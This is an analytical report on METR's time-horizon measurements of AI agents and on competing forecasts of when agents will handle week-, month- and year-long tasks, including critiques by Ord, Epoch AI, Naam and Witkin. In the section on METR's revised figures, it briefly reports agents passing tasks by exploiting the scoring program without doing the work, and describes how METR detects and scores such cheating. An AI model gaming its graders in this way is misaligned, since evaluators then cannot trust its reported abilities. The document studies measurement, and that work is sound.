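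METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI, which counts against the first possibility but leaves the second open. The study also found that training compute did not drive the acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with a model in which time horizons grow faster only when compute does.

The slowdown in compute growth and the speedup from automation might arrive at about the same time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected compute growth to start slowing in about four years, but also suggested that automation might substantially speed up AI research once agents had one-month horizons. The release of GPT-5 made its forecast more cautious, with a probability of about 15% that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, down from about 25% at the beginning of 2025. If agents reach one-month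 tasks in 2027, automation has only some months to take effect before OpenAI's projected slowdown in about 2028, and if they don't reach them until 2029, compute growth slows first.

### Was the recent pace a one-time gain?

Horizons have grown faster since 2024. The early 2026 post that put this growth at tenfold a year suggests that it sped up because companies expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a reward for correct results changes how it works. Companies had previously spent very little on it, so they could increase it many times over without total compute growing any faster. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The post therefore predicts that growth will ease in 2026 or 2027 and return to a seven-month doubling.

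On this account, companies keep the gains they made. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, time horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been at the old pace, which amounts to two extra years of progress at that pace.

A return to the old pace would also have little effect on the nearest dates. If task length starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every three and a half months, agents reach one-month tasks in March 2027 and one-year tasks in April 2028. If the doubling time goes back to seven months at the start of 2027, they reach one-month tasks around the beginning of June 2027, a delay of less than three months, and one-year tasks in mid-2029, a delay of more than a year.

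Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* had made a similar argument in October 2025, with figures for the cost. Suppose that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs 0.01. Making reinforcement learning ten times as large raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.1, or about 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 2, and a third raises it to 11, which is 5.5 times as much.

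A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that the two stages already cost the same for its model Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind and could perhaps make one more cheap tenfold increase.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns for the computing power it uses. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model think with about 100 times as much compute raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from longer thinking takes 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

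Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to read slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scales, one method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute. Companies had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of their costs, and they have probably improved it since.

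That objection weakens Ord's estimate of the returns but not his calculation of the cost. Even an efficient method is no longer nearly free once it takes up half of the training budget. Better methods can delay the slowdown, but people outside the companies can't easily tell for how long.

### Paying for longer thinking

If training gains become expensive, companies can still let agents think longer on each task. Ord expects much of the remaining growth to come from this, but companies have to pay for the extra thinking every time someone uses the agent.

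METR's measurements can hide such costs because METR generally lets an agent use more computing power until its results stop improving, to find the best it can do. In December 2025, Ord used one of METR's charts to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work completed, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, about the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour at its full horizon, 90-minute tasks, where it failed half the time.

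Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall further and further behind the trend. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, the correlation was weak, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models may have been several times too high.

Epoch AI replies that high prices don't last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models catch up with larger ones, models learn to reason more briefly, and chips improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) to solve 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

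If costs fall at Epoch AI's rate, an agent that can do a month-long task at ten times the cost of a person would match the human cost after 12 to 17 months. The lag between an agent first completing tasks of a record length and doing so affordably would be roughly constant, unless each new record costs more relative to human work than the last, as Ord suspects. Epoch AI adds that costs may appear to fall faster on benchmarks than they do in ordinary work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

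In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought there was room for about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the usual compute. He also said METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending on each task.

Growth was still fast in 2026. METR's November update has horizons doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who cites The Information. The forecast that growth would ease in 2026 or 2027 can now be right only if it eases in 2027. The main test of Ord's prediction is still to come. Horizons alone would test it poorly, because rising spending per task could hide a slowdown in the models themselves. That slowdown would show up sooner in the cost of reaching each new record.

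### What panels of forecasters expect

People surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected much slower growth than any of METR's trend lines show. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them and members of the public when AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026.

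| Group | Even odds of 80% success on eight-hour tasks | Median 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. But eight hours is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours, so taking until 2030 to reach it means doubling about every two and a half to three years, even slower than growth after 2028 in the OpenAI scenario.

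The two medians may come from different people, so this calculation may not describe any one expert's view. Some experts may also have read "eight hours or more" as including much longer tasks. Even so, the gap is large. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the forecasts for the end of the year. If the horizon doubles every seven months from there, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. Growth would therefore have to slow sharply and soon for the median expert's date to be right, and none of the arguments about compute predicts a slowdown that large before 2028.

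The institute did not report forecasts for week-long or month-long tasks. If agents reach eight-hour tasks at 80% success in 2030 and the horizon then doubles every seven months, they reach one-month tasks in 2032 or 2033. The panel's dates for general AI are much later. General AI here means a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened.

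Forecasters have also doubted that AI able to complete month-long tasks would lead to much faster progress. METR (2025) reports a survey on the chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The median estimate was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

Forecasting platforms appear to have no question about month-long horizons. The closest to a question about week-long horizons is Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, where traders bet play money. In early 2026, they gave a 14% chance that METR would measure a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year, and their median forecast was between 20 and 21 hours. The odds depend on what METR publishes, so they may partly reflect doubt that METR would have enough long tasks to measure such a horizon.

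In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, traders responded to new models by raising the chance of a horizon of at least 12 hours from about a third in December 2025 to 57% in February. The forecast on Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* is July 2027, but the question covers only an OpenAI model about the size of GPT-4.1, and only two people had made a forecast.

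## How have the projections fared against later measurements?

Since March 2025, measured time horizons have grown much faster than METR's main projection, which used the 212-day doubling time of models released since 2019. They have stayed close to an alternative projection based only on the 2024 models, whose horizons doubled every 104 days. METR considered that alternative too uncertain to adopt. The table starts both projections from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and shows the horizon each projection gives for the release dates of later models.

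| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted at 212 days | Predicted at 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours, later 3.6 | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours, later 5.3 | 2.4 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.1 hours | 10 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.8 hours | 15 hours |
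| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 hours, in press reports | 6.2 hours | 41 hours |

The o3 figures and the first GPT-5 figure are METR's originals, which tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the online forum LessWrong. The later figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's revised task suite, TH1.1. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the least certain.

Measurement noise probably does not explain why the slower rate's prediction was too low. The 212-day rate predicts 3.1 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, well below the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The faster rate's prediction of 10 hours is inside the interval, but an interval this wide would also contain many other predictions, so the close match in the last column is partly luck.

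METR had also said in 2025 that it was fairly confident only that horizons doubled between one and four times a year. Going from one hour to 40 in 18 months takes about three and a half doublings a year, within that range. The narrower projection was that agents would complete week-long tasks between March 2027 and March 2029. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, they did so six months before that range began.

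### Why the faster trend was hard to recognise

In August 2025, the slower trend still looked right. By METR's original figures, the horizon grew from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a doubling every 197 days. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled in about 100 days. Lee points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier.

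None of these gaps is a good estimate of the trend, because an error in either model's horizon greatly changes the result. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein on the Claude Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Projections based on a seven-month doubling time were too slow even from a newer starting point. The course page *AI Doubling Rate* starts from about 5 hours in November 2025 and projects 10 hours in June 2026, a work week in August 2027 and a work month in October 2028. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 10 hours four months ahead of this schedule, and GPT-6 Astra apparently reached a work week 11 months ahead of it.

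Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may have come from models' time horizons growing through the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range in 2023, and o1's was above it by the end of 2024. This doesn't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a one-hour horizon.

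### Why METR revised its own figures

METR's estimates for a given model can change long after its release. For TH1.1, METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the original suite. The others were no longer publicly available, would have needed major changes to the agent program, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Most new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but GPT-5's horizon still rose by more than half. At 104 days per doubling, that increase equals about two months of progress.

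In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that tends to flatten the fitted success curves. If a model solves most tasks in the suite, its 50% point is near or beyond the longest tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the model's horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the mistake had added about a quarter of a doubling to the horizon, so correcting it moves projected dates by roughly a month.

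The measured horizon also depends on how METR scores cheating. An agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work. METR runs each agent six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. These decisions can change a strong model's horizon substantially, because the estimate depends on a small number of very long tasks.

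Measuring a model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't measure every release. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Agents therefore reached each task length no later than the date in the measured series, and possibly earlier with a model METR didn't measure.

### How wrong could the human times be?

METR treats the human times as exact when it fits its curves. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in those times.

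The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a 2.3-fold difference in the starting horizon moves every projected date by just over five months. With a starting horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a 10% change in the doubling time moves the projected date for month-long tasks by about 50 days and the date for year-long tasks by about 97 days, counting working time only.

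ErnestScribbler also included the failed human attempts that METR drops. This raised horizons by 28% to 47%, or one and a half to two and a half months of progress at 131 days per doubling, but did not change the growth rate much. Leaving out those attempts has therefore probably made METR's horizons somewhat too short without making its growth rate much too low.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with the times for easy ones. Correcting for this would lengthen the times for harder tasks and shorten the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it. The analysis is also new, and AI wrote practically all of its code, so its exact percentages deserve some caution until someone repeats it.

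### Why measurements above 16 hours were unreliable

The original suite was not built for agents that could handle 16-hour tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 added longer ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few of those to allow a precise estimate of its horizon. Cotra notes that, of the 14 long software tasks the model solved at least some of the time, it solved only four reliably.

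When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added the warning about measurements above 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as reaching the upper edge of METR's range, at roughly 16 hours. That number is best read as a lower bound, because a model with a true horizon of 40 hours might have gotten a similar result on this suite.

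The earlier 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is also limited evidence, because its interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than a year of progress even at the fast rate, and includes the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra seven months later. The ranking of the models is more certain than their separate intervals suggest, because estimates for models that attempt the same tasks share many of the same errors, but the size of the gap between them is much less certain.

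### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast how long AI agents' horizons would be by the end of the year. She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing at that rate would give somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, she set her median higher, at 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

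To grow from 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year, the time horizon would have to double about every 178 days, and to reach 40 hours it would have to double every 134 days. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR published TH1.1, which found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. On that trend, the horizon would be about 42 hours at the end of the year, just above her 80th percentile. Cotra gave the recent trend some weight, but in effect treated its continuation as unlikely.

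Then METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such fast progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it.

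Her second reason for the change was that agents had produced a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer) and a new version of a large game. These projects would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than most people had expected. Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks with such precise specifications. She did not apply that figure directly to METR's tasks because they give an agent less guidance.

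Her March guess requires the horizon to double every 107 days, from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours in September is a little below that path. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from there, it will reach about 85 hours at the end of the year. The January median was clearly too low, and the March guess may turn out slightly too high. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks again before it measured Astra.

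Several people can share a long project, so a colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring its length by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. A year-long project that a dozen people could finish in a month would then count as a one-month task. Projections that use one person's time would have AI agents completing that project much later.

### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

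On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on public models and the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. According to its title, those abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks, called TH2, would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and that some are more open-ended.

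Faisal cites The Information, a technology news outlet, for both the work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra and the 3.6-month doubling time. The work week is a rounded figure, so the 40 hours in the table could easily be 30 or 50. At this doubling time, either value would change a projected date by less than two months.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar estimate using Anthropic's internal capability index. Naam reports that Todd estimated the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His conversion from index points to hours relies on METR's earlier measurements, so the two estimates are not fully independent, but his method did not require new week-long tasks.

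Human completion times for week-long tasks are a likely weak point. To time three people on one 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 120 hours of skilled work, and some of the people would probably fail. Even in TH1.1, most tasks above eight hours had estimated rather than measured human times. If the times for week-long tasks were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a measured horizon of 40 hours could correspond to a true horizon of anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

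Both press accounts understate the change in doubling time because they give the figure in METR's original chart as about four months, when it was seven. Four months is close to the trend in the later data. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, is about half the original, but it is within the 107-to-161-day interval that METR gave in January 2026 for models since 2023. The November result therefore supports the faster trend but does not show that growth sped up again during 2026.

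If agents' 50% horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach one work month in April 2027 and one work year in May 2028. The 104-day trend in METR's 2025 paper also gives April 2027 for one work month. If the human times are off by a factor of 2.3, both dates would move a little over four months earlier or later.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also tested abilities for which nobody can yet project a date. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good design requires judgment about what is worth measuring, which a program cannot easily check. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

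Accounts of the first exercise differ. According to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal's article likewise says no model cleared the bar. But Newsroom America also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's own wording is the better guide, and it suggests that the models improved a good deal and are now close to the threshold, but that their designs are not yet dependable.

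The gap may exist because reinforcement learning is easier to use in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, than in work where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks.

A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is evidence of progress, but it can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The projected dates for month-long and year-long tasks therefore apply to work with results that someone can check. A forecaster who extends them to research as a whole has to guess how far AI agents' judgment lags behind their performance on checkable work.

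### A curve that rose too fast

Not every projection was too slow. According to Naam, the curve published in 2025 for *AI 2027*'s fast scenario had AI completing months-long tasks by November 2026 and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's discussion noted that the curve reached four hours by the end of 2025 and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

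The commenter was right. The record 80% horizon was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview raised it to 3.1 hours. METR found that older models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the same is true of GPT-6 Astra, its reported 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of between 7 and 10 hours. That is far short of a work month, but already two to three times the 3.4 hours that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected for the end of 2026.

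Growth could still be accelerating, even though this curve failed. The simpler rule from the AI 2027 forecast, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, gives 2.5 hours for April 2026 and 7.7 hours for September. From the same starting point, a constant doubling time of 104 days gives 3.8 and 10 hours. The 3.1 hours measured for Claude Mythos Preview is about halfway between the two April figures, and both September figures fit the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

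The measurements so far rule out the seven-month doubling and the steepest curve, but they aren't enough to determine which of the two rules in between, the accelerating one or the constant one, is right. Those two will be easier to tell apart on longer tasks, where their projected dates are further apart. At 80% success, the accelerating rule reaches a work month in July 2027 and the constant rule in October 2027. For a work year, the dates are December 2027 and November 2028.

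### The main projections side by side

In the table, "overtaken" means agents reached a task length before the projected date, assuming that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026. An asterisk marks an unpublished date that follows from a projection's inputs. A dash means the projection has no date for that length.

| Published | Projection | Doubling time | Success rate | Work week | Work month | Work year | Status in November 2026 |
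|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues, trend since 2019 | 7 months | 50% | 2027 to 2029 | late 2028 to early 2031 | – | Week overtaken |
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues, 2024 trend | about 3.5 months | 50% | August 2026* | around 2027 | – | Week about on time |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* curve | accelerating | 80% | – | by November 2026 | by the end of 2027 | Month not reached |
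| Late 2025 | Whitfill and colleagues | lengthens as compute growth slows | 50% | – | 2033 | – | Open |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 7 months | 80% | summer 2029* | – | – | Open |
| March 2026 | AI Digest, long-run trend | 7 months | 50% | 2028 | 2029 | – | Week overtaken |
| March 2026 | AI Digest, recent trend | 4 months | 50% | – | 2027 | – | Open |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | about 4 months | 50% | September 2026* | May 2027* | – | Week about on time |
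| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | not specified | not specified | – | mid-2028 | – | Open |
| October 2026 | Malo and colleagues, trend since 2023 | 129 days | 50% | December 2026 | September 2027 | December 2028* | Week overtaken |
| October 2026 | Malo and colleagues, trend since 2023 | similar | 80% | – | September 2028 | January 2030 | Open |
| October 2026 | Malo and colleagues, trend since 2019 | longer | 50% | November 2027 | November 2028 | – | Week overtaken |
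| October 2026 | Malo and colleagues, trend since 2019 | longer | 80% | – | August 2030 | August 2032 | Open |

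## How far do the projected dates apply to real work?

Almost all of these dates come from METR's test tasks, so they apply to ordinary work only if agents do about as well on it. Lee explains that they might not, because test tasks are self-contained and their results are easy to check. At work, a task often depends on other tasks and other people, the goal can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's experiments with messier tasks and real software issues gave only limited evidence about such work. A more direct test became possible in September 2026, when OpenAI began to publish how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them.

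### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need.

OpenAI had described its method two months earlier in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It used an AI agent to classify researchers' requests as successes or failures, and sorted them by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. METR timed people doing most of its original tasks, but nobody timed a person doing the work in OpenAI's data. OpenAI changed the method somewhat for November, so the details may differ.

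In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention from a researcher. That September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, yet in October its agents failed at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Human help explains the difference, because the intern works under human direction, while November's rates are for agents working alone.

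Success also varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appeared in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows include both broad categories and single tasks.

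| Kind of work | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

METR mainly studies coding, yet three of the four lowest rates are for building or writing software. An average time horizon for "research tasks" therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in that mix, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers may have learned which requests work, which would exaggerate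 progress, or started to trust agents with harder requests, which would hide it.

### What horizon do these rates imply?

The two length brackets are enough for a rough estimate. The geometric middle of the shorter bracket is 2.8 hours, and that of the longer one is 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the success rates at those two points gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
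|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | about 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

At 50% success, the time horizon on OpenAI's own work grew somewhat more slowly than the 3.6-month doubling time in press reports of METR's November update, but faster than the seven-month one in METR's 2025 paper. The estimated 80% horizon barely grew, but that estimate is much less certain because both measured success rates are far below 80%. Rounding in the published percentages alone means the 80% horizon could have been 9 to 17 minutes in March and 12 to 21 minutes in October, so it could have shrunk slightly or more than doubled.

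OpenAI's benchmark results suggest faster growth over a similar period. The Russian article reports that the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If the horizon doubles with every five index points, it doubles every 3.7 months. The difference fits Epoch AI's warning that progress on tasks with hard-to-check results may not have sped up as much as progress on its benchmarks.

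If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's work keeps doubling every five months from 2.2 hours, it will reach a work month in May 2029. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach that length in late August 2028. The same calculation from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours on METR's tasks gives April 2027. On this evidence, the horizon on real research work inside an AI company trails the horizon on the test tasks by 16 months to a little over two years.

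### Naam's case against the graphs

The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion from the same data in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the day of METR's November update. He argues that charts based on METR's tasks badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

Naam compares real-world and benchmark horizons at 80% success. He bases the real-world horizons on OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google released with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He adjusts OpenAI's success rates upwards because researchers sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests and the tools an agent relies on sometimes break. He gets the benchmark horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons with the five-point rule.

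| | 80% horizon on real tasks | Benchmark-based estimate is longer by | Benchmark-based estimate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 33 times | 8.8 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 times | about 6 hours |

Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high. He also shows Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, but that would be 110 to 150 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so the 33-fold gap must come from a lower estimate. That gap implies 8.8 hours, which is close to what METR's usual gap between 50% and 80% success suggests for GPT-6 Astra.

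Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close even large gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, and a 100-fold gap is less than seven doublings, or two years. His argument against the projections therefore depends mostly on the growth rate. He reports that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. The Google data cover only one period, so they do not measure growth.

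Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. This differs from what METR found at Anthropic, but the companies may differ too.

### Does he compare like with like?

Naam fairly uses 80% success on both sides. The rough estimate from OpenAI's two brackets also gives 16 minutes, but the exact match is partly luck because he used fuller data and adjusted the rates. But using 80% makes the gap look especially large. At 50%, GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

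The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to the mix of tasks. If agents nearly always succeeded at one half of requests, whatever their length, but failed half the time on the other half, even on five-minute tasks, their overall success rate could not exceed 75% and there would be no 80% horizon. OpenAI's rates of 79% for one kind of work and 25% for another suggest a milder form of this split. Progress on the easier kinds would then raise the 50% horizon and leave the 80% horizon almost unchanged.

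Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect. If the classifier labels a three-hour job as a ten-minute one and the agent fails, the success rate for short tasks goes down. METR's human times also contain errors, but METR at least has recorded times from people for many of its tasks.

Task length also depends on who does the task. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need. OpenAI's estimates don't specify the person, but for OpenAI's own research, the natural choice is someone who knows the code. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, as the contractors did on METR's own software, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours.

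Allowing for context would thus cut the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam accepts that METR expected such a difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, but replies that the gaps are much larger. The 18-fold gap at 50% success, though, is at the top of METR's range, so context probably explains a good part of it but could explain all of it only in the extreme case.

Human help is harder to compare. METR's agents work alone from instructions meant to be complete, whereas a researcher may start with a vague request and expect to refine it. An agent that needed a second message may then count as having failed to work autonomously. Naam's adjustment accounts for some of this difference. The company data may also include work by cheaper or older models, while the benchmark estimates are for the best ones.

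Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project appears to have published a reply to Naam. Both had already allowed for much of the gap, as he acknowledges. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons there are very different in length. Lifland allowed for the same kind of gap when he set a ten-year requirement for a superhuman coder.

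Naam is right that a nine-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean an agent can reliably do a nine-hour job at OpenAI. His claim about growth has weaker support. It holds at 80% success, where the data are most sensitive to mislabelled tasks and changes in the mix of tasks. At 50% success, growth on OpenAI's work was only moderately slower than on METR's tasks.

### Witkin's objections to the tasks and the people

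Witkin thinks the problem starts with the test itself. He points out that no model in METR's 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. METR responds that success rates rose about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half. The 30% figure also covers only models from early 2025 or before, so it doesn't show how well current models do on messy tasks.

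Witkin also found that some models may have seen the answers. METR reported that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of its longer tasks, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 paper. Eleven of those 35 contained tasks with public solutions, and in ten more the tasks were public but the solutions weren't. Memorised answers would make the measured horizons too long, but they would make horizons appear to grow only if each new model had memorised more answers than the last. That is possible, since newer models train on more text and may retain more of it.

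Witkin's main complaint is that too few people attempted the tasks for anyone to generalise to all software engineers. For HCAST, 140 engineers made 563 attempts, and METR found most of the engineers through its employees' professional contacts. The 2025 paper had only about three successful attempts per task.

Kwa and colleagues targeted a narrower group, people who already know the field. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that random errors in their times barely affect the trend. However, a bias shared by all the times would not cancel out. If METR's contacts are twice as fast as other engineers, horizons based on the other engineers' times would be twice as long, and the projected dates should be one doubling time earlier.

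Witkin adds that METR paid people by the hour, so slow work earned more. That would create the opposite bias, making the recorded times too long. But METR also paid bonuses. Someone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received a further bonus at the full rate. For an engineer on $75 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average, the bonus for being fastest is $300, while working an extra hour pays $75. The incentive to work slowly therefore applies mainly to people who don't expect to be fastest. Even if everyone took twice as long as necessary, correcting the recorded times would delay the projected dates by only one doubling time.

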